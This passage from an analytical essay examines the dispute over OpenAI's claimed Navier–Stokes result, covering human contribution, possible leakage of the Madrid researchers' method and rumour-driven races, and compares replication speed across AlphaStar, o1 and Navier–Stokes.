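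The sides also disagree about how much people contributed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", and later that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics (TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*). Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, because a whole team had worked on the problem. People did a good deal of steering, even if the agents supplied all the mathematics. OpenAI's own account describes people moving agents between problems and passing the best ideas from one group to another.

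The shared method is weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. Most other groups were studying flows without an outside force, as Martínez-Zoroa confirmed to Howlett (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). But versions C and D allow one, so agents told to find a blowup had a reason to consider it, and the Madrid papers were public. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof was totally different from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Scientific American). OpenAI said in a written statement that the proofs "differ significantly". Both accounts could be true if the proofs share a strategy but differ in the details.

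If OpenAI's account is right, this is the clearest case so far of a demonstration effect, although the demonstration had not happened. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, but they had solved only the forced Euler problem. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reproduces a rumour, circulating at the time, that Anthropic would announce a Navier–Stokes solution by its model Claude. The rumour included no method, and its specifics were wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company tried the problem because of such rumours and was "curious if ours could do it too".

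Even then, the rumour explains only why OpenAI started on 1 September. The company had a new model, unusually strong at mathematics, that had been in training for four days, and it might well have tried the same problems within weeks anyway. The rumour also prompted OpenAI to try every open Millennium problem, and it solved one. It chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler result, and it took an approach from the Madrid papers.

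If Buckmaster's suspicions are right, the case is much weaker evidence about the effect of knowing that something is possible. If OpenAI heard that the pair were using a smooth outside force, it would have learned which direction to search in, as Baker's laboratory did from the AlphaFold 2 talk. If the model trained on the pair's drafts, it could have absorbed part of the method. According to TNW, the agents' logs would help settle the matter, as would knowing which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data.

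Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compared the episode with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions for fear of such races. Starting a month earlier makes little difference when a system takes a year to build, but if agents need only four days, most of the lag is the time before someone decides to start, which a rumour can shorten. An attempt is still expensive, since Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

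### What separates the quick cases from the slow one?

| | AlphaStar | o1 | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals had | Outline, then a full paper | Results, an outline and use of the model | A false rumour and other people's published work; possibly more |
| Time to the first strong result | 13 months from the paper | Just over 4 months | 4 days |
| How teams checked progress | Games against a varied league and strong humans | Problems with known answers | Proof software |
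| Main reward for success | A research result | A competitive product | Prestige and publicity |

AlphaStar's rivals had the most detailed account of the method and were the slowest, so disclosure alone can't explain the differences in speed. The two quick cases had useful methods already in print and an easy, reliable way to check whether an attempt had worked. A program can mark a mathematics answer in a fraction of a second, and Lean can check a proof whatever its source. StarCraft teams lack such a reliable check, because a team can win thousands of games against its own programs and still lose to a strategy that none of them uses. Teams trying to match IsoDDE on unfamiliar drug molecules lack an easy one, because every new test case requires a measured structure.

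Other explanations also fit these cases. The quick cases are also the later ones, and by 2024 far more companies had the staff and hardware to act on a rival's result than in 2019. By 2026, AI agents could do much of the work. Reasoning models also attracted money that StarCraft never did because they had commercial value, so demand, funding and computing power all rose together. One slow case and two quick ones are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, or whether StarCraft would have been slow to replicate in any year.
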